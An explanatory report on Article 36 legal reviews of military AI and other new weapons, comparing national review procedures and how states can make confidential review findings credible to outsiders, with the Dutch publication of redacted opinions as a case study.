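# How states can make confidential legal reviews of military AI credible to outsiders

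## What a weapons review is and what outsiders need to know about it

A weapons review is a legal check that a state carries out itself, before it adopts a new weapon or way of fighting, to determine whether using it would break international law. Lawyers also call this an Article 36 review, after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Most of the rules reviewers apply come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish between military targets and civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

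Diplomats now regularly propose legal reviews as a safeguard for AI-enabled weapons. These are weapons, or software used in their targeting, in which machine learning performs or supports a function such as identifying targets. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore the main way for a state to show that it can use such systems lawfully, according to *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026). But hardly anyone outside a defence ministry can read a review, so when a state announces that a system passed, most outsiders cannot tell whether it spent two years testing the system or only completed the paperwork.

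### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review applies as soon as a state studies or develops a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and again when the state acquires or adopts one. The state must determine whether use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. The review therefore also covers human rights law, environmental law and disarmament treaties. Two careful states can reach different answers about the same weapon because they have joined different treaties.

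Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* lists 174 parties to Additional Protocol I and 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The United States and Israel review their weapons anyway, but the United States does so as a matter of policy. It denies that the protocol's Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

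Some lawyers also base the duty on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja think this basis suits AI better because it covers more than new weapons and continues to apply after fielding. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts the argument but derives a narrower duty from it, which requires only a check against IHL before fielding.

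The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". "Weapon" is easy to define as an instrument for attacking people or objects, but "means" is harder. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, McClelland (2003) extended it to equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability, such as a mine-clearing vehicle. McClelland, who was then the officer reviewing the British armed forces' land equipment, also considered software. In his view, a system that analyses target data and produces a targeting solution needs a review, but one that only plots the positions of military units on a map does not.

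Buchan draws much the same line for AI, placing navigation and terrain-mapping tools outside the scope of review. Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to pick out suspected militants and buildings in Gaza as possible targets, fall within it, even though humans made the final decisions. Buchan adds that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether it reviews targeting software depends on whether lawyers regard the software as part of the weapon.

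A "method" is the settled way a force uses a weapon; Buchan's example is a swarm of AI-enabled drones. Practitioners disagree about whether the review should cover tactics and rules of engagement. The standard handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), includes both. It comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and advises states on it. McClelland leaves both out, because rules of engagement belong to a particular operation and nobody can anticipate them years ahead.

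A weapon counts as "new" if it is new to the state, so a state that buys a second-hand weapon must review it. An upgrade also needs a review if it changes what the weapon can do, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter. That distinction is hard to apply to software that its makers retrain every few months. So when a state says it reviews all new weapons, outsiders still can't tell whether it reviewed the targeting software, or last month's version of it.

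The phrase "in some or all circumstances" matters just as much, because a weapon's use may be lawful in some settings and unlawful in others. In such cases, the reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions, which should then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. It would be sensible to approve the vehicle for the first setting only.

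In *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, Dienelt (2018) infers from the wording that a weapon can pass if it has a single lawful use. Germany applies a stricter test and looks for enough scenarios in which a militarily meaningful use would be lawful. Outsiders therefore learn very little from hearing that a weapon passed unless they also know the conditions.

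### No set procedure and no duty to publish

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review, what evidence they should use, or how thorough they should be. The ICRC (2019) interprets it as requiring a standing procedure that covers all weapons. Buchan thinks states can use an ad hoc panel or a single official instead of a standing committee. In principle, he would even accept a field commander with a legal adviser, though he doubts that a commander could manage the review of an AI system. Whoever carries out the review for a state is its reviewing authority. Dienelt classifies the duty as one of conduct rather than result, with no standard for how well a state must perform it. This makes compliance hard to judge even for someone with access to the review file.

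The law treats disclosure of a review's procedures differently from disclosure of its findings. The ICRC wrote in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol that Article 36 implies a duty to set up internal procedures, and that other parties "can ask to be informed on this point". Lawand and colleagues argue that a party must share these procedures under Article 84, which requires parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol.

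This is weaker than it sounds because many review procedures are internal ministry instructions, which a government could argue are neither laws nor regulations. When Lawand and colleagues compiled their guide, France and the United Kingdom had told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under ministry instructions, but had not made those instructions available.

A review's findings are even more protected from disclosure. According to the same commentary, a state that finds a new weapon unlawful has no automatic duty to publish that finding, because modern strategy often depends on surprising an enemy with superior technology. Lawand and colleagues likewise find no duty to publish results or share them with other states. In at least four countries, freedom-of-information laws cover review decisions, with exemptions for national security. Otherwise, states are only encouraged to exchange information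 about their reviews, as International Red Cross conferences urged them to do in 1999 and 2003. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, extends the request to substantive results "to the extent feasible".

During the negotiations of the 1970s, some delegations proposed stronger alternatives. One was a committee of 31 states that would consider bans and restrictions on particular conventional weapons, and another was an independent institution to gather facts about weapons. Dienelt recounts that opponents said this implied disarmament, which lay outside the conference's remit. McClelland later rejected the idea of an international reviewing agency because it would need highly sensitive data from every state, and disclosure at that level "simply will not happen".

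### Why the file stays secret

A thorough review file is a compact description of how a weapon works and where it fails. McClelland distinguishes two kinds of damage from releasing it. Strategically, the list of weapons under review shows what a country's future forces will look like. Operationally, performance figures reveal the limits of a force's reach, from which an opponent can infer its commanders' options.

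The file also draws on the weapon's "concept of use", the plan for using it on the battlefield, which takes account of its known vulnerabilities. Releasing the file would therefore reveal tactics as well as engineering details.

Some of the confidential information used in a weapons review belongs to parties other than the reviewing state. A state that buys a weapon abroad often receives less scientific documentation than the seller holds, because the seller is protecting its own security and intellectual property. The buyer can seldom publish what it does receive without permission. Suppliers matter even more with AI. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private developers hold much of the information and expertise that a meaningful review needs, and that trade secrets, liability concerns and classification can keep it even from the reviewing state.

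Conditions of use are the hardest part of a review to disclose. In Buchan's example, a humanitarian lawyer would most want to see the restriction to slow driving in good weather published. An enemy would want that too, because the restriction shows when the vehicle performs worst.

McClelland concluded that a review with the sensitive parts removed would be "worthless" as an audit, because the cuts would take out the information a reader needs to judge its rigour. He was a serving reviewer defending the existing system, but this is a good argument against publishing a redacted review. It does not rule out letting a trusted third party read the whole file, or letting somebody confirm a fact about the file without releasing any of it. As Buchan notes, secrecy also breeds scepticism about whether states review their weapons rigorously, or at all.

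### Who is asking

An outsider, for present purposes, is anyone without access to the classified review file. That takes in people with very different questions.

The public mostly wants to know that someone checked whether the weapon was lawful, and that a named minister or officer will be held responsible if the check was poor. Test data would mean little to most citizens. Legislators approve the budget and can summon ministers, so they also want to know whether the ministry overrode its own lawyers. Like the public, most legislators cannot see the review file.

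Allies have practical reasons to ask about a review, since they may fight beside the weapon, supply it with data or buy it. Lawand and colleagues stress that a buyer must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the vendor's opinion or another state's evaluation. An allied buyer therefore needs performance data, and has a fair chance of getting some under a confidentiality agreement.

Rivals are the hardest audience because they start from disbelief and would use any technical detail to defeat the weapon. They want to know that it will spare their civilians and stay within any limits the reviewer set. Some governments are sceptical of legal reviews themselves. Jevglevskaja records India as sceptical of them in general, and China and Brazil as sceptical of their value for autonomous weapons. At United Nations talks on such weapons in 2016, some delegations saw limited value in national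 reviews without common international standards.

Humanitarian bodies want to influence practice as well as monitor it. The ICRC has asked states to share what they learned from reviewing existing weapons with autonomous functions, since that experience could help set international limits. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, reports three lessons from other fields of regulation, which are to consider making certain results or processes public, to involve independent bodies in enforcement, and to settle who is politically accountable for the outcome.

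### The four claims

Despite these differences, every state that wants outsiders to trust its reviews has to convince them of the same four things: that a review took place, that the reviewers were competent and independent, that the test record was adequate, and that the state complied with the review's conclusion. The test record consists of the trials, simulations and analyses of the system's behaviour that support the legal conclusion.

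The first claim is significant because few states are known to have review mechanisms, although the Protocol binds 174. The ICRC knew of nine in 2006. Dienelt counted thirteen that had publicly confirmed theirs by 2018, and Jevglevskaja found at least twenty, some based on statements in diplomatic meetings. Jevglevskaja, who attended the UN talks in 2019, remarks that a lay participant could easily have thought most of the states in the room conscientiously reviewed their weapons.

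The second claim is about both competence and impartiality, and the arrangements in most countries support competence better. Most states with a review mechanism place it under the defence ministry, typically in the department that buys the weapons. Lawand and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the same ministry issues the instructions for handling a weapon, but they warn that the reviewing body must be able to work impartially. Besides knowing the law, a reviewer of an AI-enabled weapon has to understand how its developers trained and tested it, or work closely with people who do.

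A well-reasoned legal opinion can still rest on poor evidence, so the test record needs a separate claim. McClelland observed that manufacturers' documents concentrate on a weapon's strengths, and that the cost of destructive testing encourages states to use computer models instead. Machine learning makes the test record more important and harder to judge, for reasons that need a separate section.

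The fourth claim is about what happened after the review. In some countries the reviewing authority can effectively veto a weapon, while in others it gives advice. Lawyers disagree about what Article 36 requires after a negative finding. Dienelt finds no duty to take any specific action. Lawand and colleagues hold that development or acquisition should stop as a matter of law, and in its 2021 factsheet the ICRC likewise insists that states give effect to the reviewer's determination. Whoever is right, an outsider cannot see whether the programme stopped, or whether the restriction to good weather reached the soldiers operating the vehicle.

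The four claims do not cover whether the reviewer interpreted the law correctly, because evidence about a review cannot settle a dispute over what the law means. Goussac and Liivoja make the related point that a national procedure applies existing rules and does nothing to create a common understanding of them.

The Martens clause is an old treaty provision that invokes the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. On one view, states must test every new weapon directly against those principles, which would count strongly against machines that select human targets. Buchan regards the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules. Someone who holds the first view will not be reassured by proof that a state following the second reviewed its weapon very carefully. According to the campaign group Article 36, the ICRC holds that the fundamental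 questions about the human role in using force cannot be left "solely" to national reviews.

### How far a disclosure should persuade

States can offer many kinds of evidence for the four claims, from a minister's assurance to an outside audit, and a common yardstick helps in comparing them. The likelihood test supplies one: a disclosure persuades only so far as a careless state would be less likely to produce it than a careful one. It is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

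odds after the disclosure = odds before it × (share of careful states that would produce it ÷ share of careless states that would produce it)

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an outsider thinks a state is equally likely to be careful or careless, as if it were drawn at random from 100 careful and 100 careless states. The state announces that it reviews all its weapons thoroughly. All 100 careful states would say this, and so would 95 of the careless ones, because they lose nothing by saying it. Of the 195 states that would say it, 100 are careful, so the outsider's belief that the state is careful rises from 50% to about 51%.

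Now suppose the state passes an audit by someone with access to the file, and that 90 of the careful states would pass but only 20 of the careless ones. Of the 110 that pass, 90 are careful, so an outsider's confidence that the state is careful rises to about 82%.

| Illustrative disclosure | Careful states that would produce it | Careless states that would produce it | Belief that the state is careful, from even odds |
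|---|---|---|---|
| Public assurance | 100% | 95% | about 51% |
| Passed audit | 90% | 20% | about 82% |

Ten of the careful states fail this audit, and when a state fails, the outsider's estimate of the chance that it is careful drops to about 11%. This risk is unavoidable because the outsider would learn nothing from a pass if every state were sure to pass.

The audit's effect also depends on what the rival believed beforehand. A rival that gives the state only a one-in-ten chance of being careful raises that to about 33% after the same audit, which is a large shift but still leaves it thinking the state is probably careless. If the rival also suspects that the auditor is pliable and would pass 80% of careless states, its estimate rises only from 10% to about 11%. An auditor's independence therefore affects how much the audit can show, and a state cannot make up for a weak auditor by describing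 the audit at greater length. Repeating an audit helps only if the second auditor would catch what the first one missed.

The test also helps with a disagreement between the practitioners. Goussac and Liivoja believe reviews can build confidence without states disclosing any results, provided states share how they conduct reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against which standards. McClelland's remarks on sanitised reviews suggest that an outsider would learn nothing useful about rigour.

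Both can be right because they address different claims. Only around twenty states are known to have a review procedure, so publishing a detailed one helps distinguish states that have set up a review system from those that have not. That is evidence for the first claim. It is much weaker evidence for the third, because a careless state can copy a good procedure from the ICRC's guide and then apply it to scant test data.

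## How states say they conduct reviews

Nearly everything outsiders know about national review procedures comes from the governments that run them. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) summarises nine states' answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Seven of the states are European (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), and the other two are New Zealand and the United States. Their answers describe how a review is supposed to run, and some details may have changed since 2017.

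### The British procedure

*UK Weapon Reviews*, a short public description published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2016, makes the British procedure the easiest to follow step by step. Three military lawyers carry out the reviews, one each from the navy, army and air force. They are qualified barristers or solicitors who understand military operations. They normally serve for three years, and the senior post rotates between the services.

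The lawyers work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank that also writes military doctrine. The centre is outside the three services' chains of command, so an army lawyer reviewing an army missile does not answer to the army's commanders for the result. This protection is limited because the reviewers are still serving officers in the ministry that buys the weapons, and they will presumably need another posting after their three years at the centre.

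The lawyers first decide whether a piece of equipment needs a review. The ministry reads "means of warfare" broadly enough to include sights, laser designators, data links and "software used for processing target data", so an AI tool that suggests targets should fall within the procedure. The lawyers also consider whether new equipment changes the performance of a larger system enough for that system to need a fresh review. If they conclude that something like a new tactical radio does not need a review, they record the decision in a document they call a "non-review". This record could be valuable for AI, because the simplest way to avoid a difficult review is to describe targeting software as something else, and a later auditor could at least find out who accepted that description.

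If a review is necessary, one lawyer follows the project from development onwards. Reviews take place at three main points:

1. "Initial Gate", when the ministry commits money to developing a capability.
2. "Main Gate", when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon or piece of equipment.
3. The date the finished equipment enters service.

Any later change in what the system does or how the forces use it leads to another review. Between reviews, the procurement team must give the lawyer relevant documents as soon as they are available, including trial reports, live-firing results and computer models. The lawyer cites them in footnotes to the legal advice, so a reader with security clearance can see what evidence supports each conclusion.

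The lawyer then sends a draft to the procurement team, which checks that it describes the technology correctly and completely. This should catch a lawyer's misunderstandings of a complicated system. It is much less useful for catching omissions, because the same team supplies the evidence. A team that left out a bad trial could still approve the draft. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ministry can choose whether to run independent tests to verify a manufacturer's information.

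Finally, a second lawyer reviews the advice and both sign it. The ministry had only recently begun to formally require the second signature when it published its account. Having two lawyers sign makes a careless mistake less likely, though both belong to the same three-person office.

When forces need a weapon urgently, or alter one in response to events on the battlefield, the lawyers can give their review orally and follow it with full written advice. A weapon could therefore be in use before its written review is complete, which is a particular concern for software that a force updates during a campaign.

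The ministry's account omits how many reviews the lawyers complete, how many weapons fail, and whether anyone can overrule the lawyers.

### The American system

The United States has no single reviewing office. Since 1974, Pentagon policy has required an authorised lawyer to review each intended purchase of a weapon, but the individual services decide how to do this, as the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) explained in its reply to SIPRI. Army lawyers were already reviewing weapons during the First World War, when they judged a new armour-piercing bullet lawful, although pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

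Each service's senior military lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, is responsible for its reviews. In the Air Force, however, the General Counsel reviews weapons in special access programmes, in coordination with the Judge Advocate General "as appropriate". These programmes protect information more tightly than ordinary classification does, so they contain the Air Force weapons that outsiders know least about.

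The services also define a weapon differently. In the rules that Boulanin and Verbruggen summarised, the Army counted a component as part of a weapon system only if it had a "direct injuring or damaging effect". The Navy more broadly included components that a weapon needs to operate, but not the ships and aircraft that launch it. Software that only recommends targets could fall outside the Army's definition, but the British lawyers would have to consider it whichever service bought it.

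An American reviewer normally asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it. Questions about targeting seldom decide the outcome, because whether an attack is legal usually depends on the facts of the operation. This approach makes sense for a rifle but is less satisfactory for a system that identifies targets itself. Some autonomous weapons, however, also need separate approval from senior Pentagon officials.

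The reviewing lawyer usually cannot impose conditions alone. The lawyer can recommend training or rules of engagement, but other offices issue them. To check whether forces obeyed a condition, an outsider would have to trace it from one office to another.

The United States has a clear advantage in testing. Each military department has an independent agency that runs operational tests, and a separate Pentagon director approves the test plans for major programmes. The Pentagon requires this testing because it considers it good military practice, not because it feels legally obliged to, and it does not generally specify what evidence a reviewing lawyer must consider. But the lawyer may at least have access to test results from people outside the team developing the weapon.

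The reviews are classified, partly because they contain companies' proprietary data. Lawyers often share them with colleagues in other services, but a service that buys the same weapon still needs its own review. Foreign buyers can receive some of the information. The public can read most of the directives and regulations that govern the reviews, which is more than many governments offer, but cannot see how well a particular lawyer applied them.

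### Sweden and Australia

Sweden has had a standing review delegation since 1974. The government appoints its members, who include lawyers, doctors, military officers and weapons engineers, but the delegation is independent of the government. Agencies, including the police and coast guard, must report all their weapons projects to it. The Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects* describes a remit that runs from early studies to changes to existing weapons.

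The delegation is the most independent reviewing authority in SIPRI's compendium, but it depends on the agencies whose projects it reviews. The agency requesting a review supplies the documents and is responsible for the tests. If the results are unclear or fall short of scientific standards, the delegation can ask for more. Its technical experts come from Sweden's defence procurement and research agencies, both of which must submit their projects for review.

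The Swedish delegation's decisions are not legally binding either. If a project falls short, the delegation encourages the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use, and the agency can appeal to the government. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that the delegation completed two or three reviews a year and had to send the government an annual report. Members of the public can ask for its record of decisions and any unclassified documents. A journalist could compare the number of reviews with the number of weapons Sweden buys or modifies and ask about the difference.

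Australia's defence department told a parliamentary inquiry that Australia reviews new and "materially modified" weapons before acquiring them and before using them in operations, and that it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the same inquiry that reviews under Article 36 "lack both transparency and accountability", since they depend on good faith and states face no consequences for failing to conduct them. The subcommittee concluded that existing law could regulate military AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. This does not answer the commission's complaint, because even if the law is adequate, people outside the ministry may be unable to check whether officials follow it.

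Australia also described its procedure to other governments in a 2018 paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. In 2020, the Australian Department of Defence replaced its dedicated policy on reviewing new weapons with a general policy on legal services, according to papers it released under freedom-of-information law with most of the surrounding text removed as irrelevant to the request. Anyone relying on the 2018 paper would need to check whether the procedure changed with the policy.

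### How the nine procedures compare

The table summarises the nine procedures in SIPRI's compendium, with some details from the British and American governments' own accounts.

| State | Reviewing authority | Membership | Stage | Binding force | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Legal review commission | Six defence ministry members, including a doctor | As early as possible in study, development or purchase | Advisory, usually followed | Summary of procedure; records unclassified but restricted |
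| Germany | Defence ministry steering group | Legal branch and other relevant directorates | Earliest possible stage, sometimes in phases | Binding unless overruled | Summary of procedure; access to results decided case by case |
| Netherlands | Advisory commission | Chief of Defence, with legal, policy, procurement and medical heads | When a service asks to buy or introduce a weapon | Minister's decision binds the forces | Summary of procedure; as of 2017, opinions open only to officials who needed them |
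| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Director, with outside and military experts as needed | As soon as a weapon is under consideration | Binding | Some information on request under the information act |
| Norway | Chief of Defence's international law committee | Ministry lawyers, joint headquarters, staff college, logistics and research bodies | Usually concept or study phase | Advisory, but carries significant weight | Directive setting out the procedure |
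| Sweden | Independent delegation | Legal, technical, medical and military experts | On request, preferably early | Not legally binding | Decisions and unclassified documents on request |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section | Section lawyers, with other experts as needed | From specifications to final purchase | Purchase needs legal confirmation | Summary of procedure |
| United Kingdom | Lawyers at the doctrine centre | One lawyer from each service | Two procurement gates and entry into service | Formal legal advice; force not specified | Description of procedure |
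| United States | Authorised lawyers in each service or agency | Varies | Before acquisition | No acquisition until legal requirements are met | Directives and regulations; reviews classified |

New Zealand has the clearest rule on whether reviews are binding. No weapon can enter service there unless it passes the director's review, and there is no formal appeal. In Norway, the defence minister or the Chief of Defence can set aside the committee's advice. The Belgian commission's advice is not binding either, but if its members disagree, the Chief of Defence receives their different opinions in writing, so there would be evidence if a commander ignored a legal warning.

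The number of weapons a state rejects is a poor guide to how strict its reviews are, because a strict reviewer could formally refuse hardly any. Dutch reviewers, for example, warn a service early if they expect to refuse a weapon, so the service can withdraw its request or propose an alternative. The Netherlands had approved very few weapons without conditions, which is better evidence of strictness, though both claims come from the ministry itself.

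The Dutch also never treat a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful as sufficient. They may rely on another government's assessment, depending on whether that government is willing to support it with evidence, or on their past experience with that government. Other outsiders have similar reasons to ask for more than an assurance.

### What a published procedure can support

A published procedure shows that a state has a system for conducting reviews, which gives only general support to the first of the four claims, that a review took place. To learn that someone reviewed a particular weapon, an outsider needs evidence of that review. Norway requires the papers for a proposed acquisition to show that someone has assessed its legality, except where Article 36 obviously does not apply. Sweden keeps a record of decisions that people can ask to see. New Zealand had kept an internal record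 for only about a decade when it answered SIPRI, so there may be little to request from earlier years.

Published rules are better evidence for the second claim, that the reviewers were competent and independent, because they show qualifications and reporting lines and can expose conflicts of interest. In the Netherlands, the Chief of Defence chairs the commission and the head of the procurement organisation is a member. It is fair to ask who on the commission would object to a weapon that the armed forces badly wanted, though its conclusions may still be sound. Published rules cannot show whether a reviewer came under informal pressure.

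The rules are weakest on the third claim, about the test record, because they may specify what evidence reviewers should receive but don't show whether the tests were any good. Germany normally requires a full technical description of the weapon, including its reliability and remaining risks. The Netherlands usually leaves reliability to the procurement process, although reviewers can consider it if they have the data. Leaving it to procurement may be acceptable for ammunition, but the legality of an AI targeting system depends heavily on how often it mistakes civilians for combatants. A published procedure can therefore show that evidence is missing more easily than it can prove that the evidence was adequate.

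The fourth claim is that the state followed the review's conclusion. A procedure identifies who makes the final decision and how conditions should reach the troops. In the Netherlands, for instance, conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence. An outsider still needs evidence that those instructions exist and that the soldiers using the weapon follow them.

### How many states have a procedure

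At a 2016 round table, Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, estimated that 15 to 20 of the 174 parties to the Protocol conducted their own reviews. The examples included the United States, which is not a party, so the estimate was evidently rough. Giacca added that many other states relied on manufacturers' information and reviews by other governments. In 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* put the worldwide total at fewer than 20, and Buchan still used that figure in 2026.

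The number of states with a publicly known procedure has probably grown a little. Liivoja, writing in the *AWS Legal Review Series* of the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and France has issued instructions for its reviews. Adding these three, Australia and Israel to SIPRI's nine gives 14 named states. Jevglevskaja's broader count reached at least 20. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so if the total is about 20, only about 18 of the Protocol's 174 parties, or one in ten, have a publicly known procedure, though others may have secret ones.

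Recent meetings have produced more descriptions of national practice. Experts from eight countries, including Singapore, attended one in Sydney in 2024, but its organisers described the practice of reviewing weapons as "far from universal", according to the summary in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts gave presentations in Geneva in March 2025 on how their countries review weapons, including autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Later that year, however, Goussac and Liivoja wrote in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that the publicly available practice was relatively limited.

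States' formal statements to the UN talks have not helped much. For *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Sanders and Cavdarski examined every written submission states made between 2013 and 2023. They found clear differences in how states conduct reviews, but states' positions developed little over the decade.

Less is known about reviews in several states whose weapons matter a great deal. Israel told the UN talks in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it used only lawful means of warfare. Buchan counts Israel and the United States as the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews. India is also outside the Protocol but is not included in Buchan's count.

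As treaty parties, China, Russia and Ukraine have a duty to review new weapons. None of them appears in SIPRI's compendium, but it covers only nine states, so their absence is not evidence that they have no procedure. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian law professor, argued at the 2016 round table that reviews served the interests even of states that feared for their arms exports, but his argument does not establish what the Russian defence ministry does. Ukraine's position is especially important because its forces are adapting weapons during a war, when a slow review would be hardest to complete. A rival or humanitarian body would need to ask each of the three governments about its procedure before it could judge individual reviews.

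### Whether states outside the Protocol must review weapons

States outside the Protocol would still have to review their weapons if the duty had become customary law. A rule becomes customary law when states follow it widely and consistently, believing that the law requires it. Lawyers disagree about whether weapons reviews meet this standard. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare and William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, as sources for a customary duty narrower than the one in Article 36.

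Buchan sets out one way to argue that the review duty is a customary rule. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and more than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The case is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, and an early version of the review duty appeared in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. This approach also helps with the Baxter paradox, which is that when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule binds everyone.

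Jevglevskaja examined state practice and concluded that it was not enough to establish a customary version of Article 36. That would take extensive and almost uniform evidence that states review weapons from the earliest stage because the law requires it, and Jevglevskaja found no such evidence. Jevglevskaja also rejected the narrower claim that custom requires a review before a weapon enters service.

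The figures support Jevglevskaja's view, since it is hard to call a practice almost uniform when only about one party in ten is known to follow it. The behaviour of non-parties carries particular weight, but the two known to conduct reviews provide little evidence of a customary duty. The United States says it conducts them as a matter of policy, and Israel praised reviews in its 2016 statement without saying that custom requires them. Secrecy makes such a duty even harder to establish, because a state that reviews its weapons without telling anyone leaves almost no evidence that it does so, let alone that it feels legally obliged to.

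The narrower duty that Buchan derives from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions would still bind states such as India that have not joined the Protocol. Apart from that duty, if Jevglevskaja is right about customary law, they can skip the Article 36 review without breaking the law, although international rules on the use of weapons would still bind them.

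## Publishing review opinions with the secrets removed

A government can describe its review procedure in detail without revealing what its reviewers concluded about any weapon. The Netherlands also publishes its reviewers' opinions, which are a good test of McClelland's warning that a review with the sensitive parts removed would be "worthless" as an audit.

### How the Dutch came to publish

The Dutch defence ministry set up its reviewing authority, the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use, in May 1978. The commission's current rules are in *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014), a ministerial decision published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant. A working group drafts each opinion, and the commission must then adopt it unanimously. The opinions therefore never include a dissent,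 even if members disagreed beforehand.

For four decades the public could not read the opinions. The ministry treated them as sensitive, though not formally classified, because of operational concerns and because they contained manufacturers' commercial data. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, gave this account in a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute and added that the ministry was willing to share the commission's work with other governments.

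In 2019 the Netherlands told the GGE that states needed to be more transparent about the outcomes of their reviews. That year the commission also advised the minister to re-examine all its past opinions for possible publication. The re-examination ended in 2020, and the minister was then advised to release almost all of them, with redactions where necessary, and to publish new ones whenever possible.

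The Open Government Act, which took effect on 1 May 2022, gave this policy a firmer basis. Under the act, government information is public unless an exception applies, and agencies should publish as much as they can without waiting for a request. It applies only in the Netherlands, and a later government could amend it.

### How the ministry decides what to withhold

Boddens Hosang describes three legal grounds for withholding part of an opinion:

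- **National security.** This covers details of what the armed forces can do with a weapon.
- **International relations.** Another state may have supplied information on condition that it stays classified, or export rules such as the American arms-traffic regulations may restrict it.
- **Commercial interests.** These include manufacturing processes, ingredients and anything else that a company supplied in confidence or that could harm its market position.

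Before relying on the security exception, officials should check whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already disclosed the information, as they often have. Anyone can see equipment that troops carry in public, and much of the other information appears in procurement notices, company press releases and specialist magazines. The ministry applies a similar test to foreign and commercial information. For example, it cannot withhold a fact that consumer-safety law requires the manufacturer to publish.

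This check is sensible, but it tests each fact separately, so it can miss the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless facts reveal a secret when combined.

Many performance figures have both a public version and a more precise classified one. Officials can put the public figure in the opinion and either black out the precise one or move it to a classified annex, which stays secret when the main text is published. Boddens Hosang also distinguishes between owning a weapon, which is rarely very secret, and using it in a particular operation, which often is. Weapons reviews deal only with ownership.

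The ministry has also reduced the need for redaction by changing what its opinions cover. Earlier opinions covered health risks to Dutch personnel, so they included details of a weapon's components. A separate process now deals with those risks, and recent opinions leave the details out. Readers interested in the health risks now have to look elsewhere.

Members of parliament can sometimes read a document that the public cannot, but they are not allowed to refer to its contents in public debate. A member who found a serious flaw in the document could press the minister in private but could not tell voters about it.

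### What the published opinions contain

The government website carries at least six opinions, numbered 20 to 25 and dated 12 May 2022, eleven days after the new act took effect. The numbering suggests that at least 19 others exist. All six are headed *Advies ter zake gebruik van* ("opinion on the use of"), as in the 2022 opinion from the commission's working group, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik. None of the six concerns an AI-enabled weapon.

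| Subject | Sources the working group listed | Performance data in the text | Specific conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20. Extendable baton | Police trials, injury research, government papers | Findings from police trials | Training before issue and use |
| 21. Laser guidance kit for rockets | Maker's data sheet, US Army memorandum | No accuracy figures | Safeguards for setting the kit correctly |
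| 22. Longer-range artillery shell | Maker's document, trade magazine | Range and error figures | None |
| 23. Excalibur guided artillery shell | Two US government reports | Accuracy figures | None |
| 24. Ammunition that breaks into fragments | Mainly health and environmental studies | No accuracy figures | None |
| 25. Satellite guidance kit for artillery shells | Two defence websites, Wikipedia | Accuracy figures | None |

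In all six cases, the working group approved the weapon with conditions. For the five kinds of ammunition and guidance kit, the conditions included a separate assessment of health and environmental risks.

The artillery opinions contain surprisingly many numbers. Circular error probable, a standard measure of accuracy, is the radius of the circle in which half the rounds land. The working group put it at about 260 metres for an ordinary 155 mm shell at maximum range, about 50 metres for a shell with the satellite guidance kit, and 5 to 20 metres for Excalibur.

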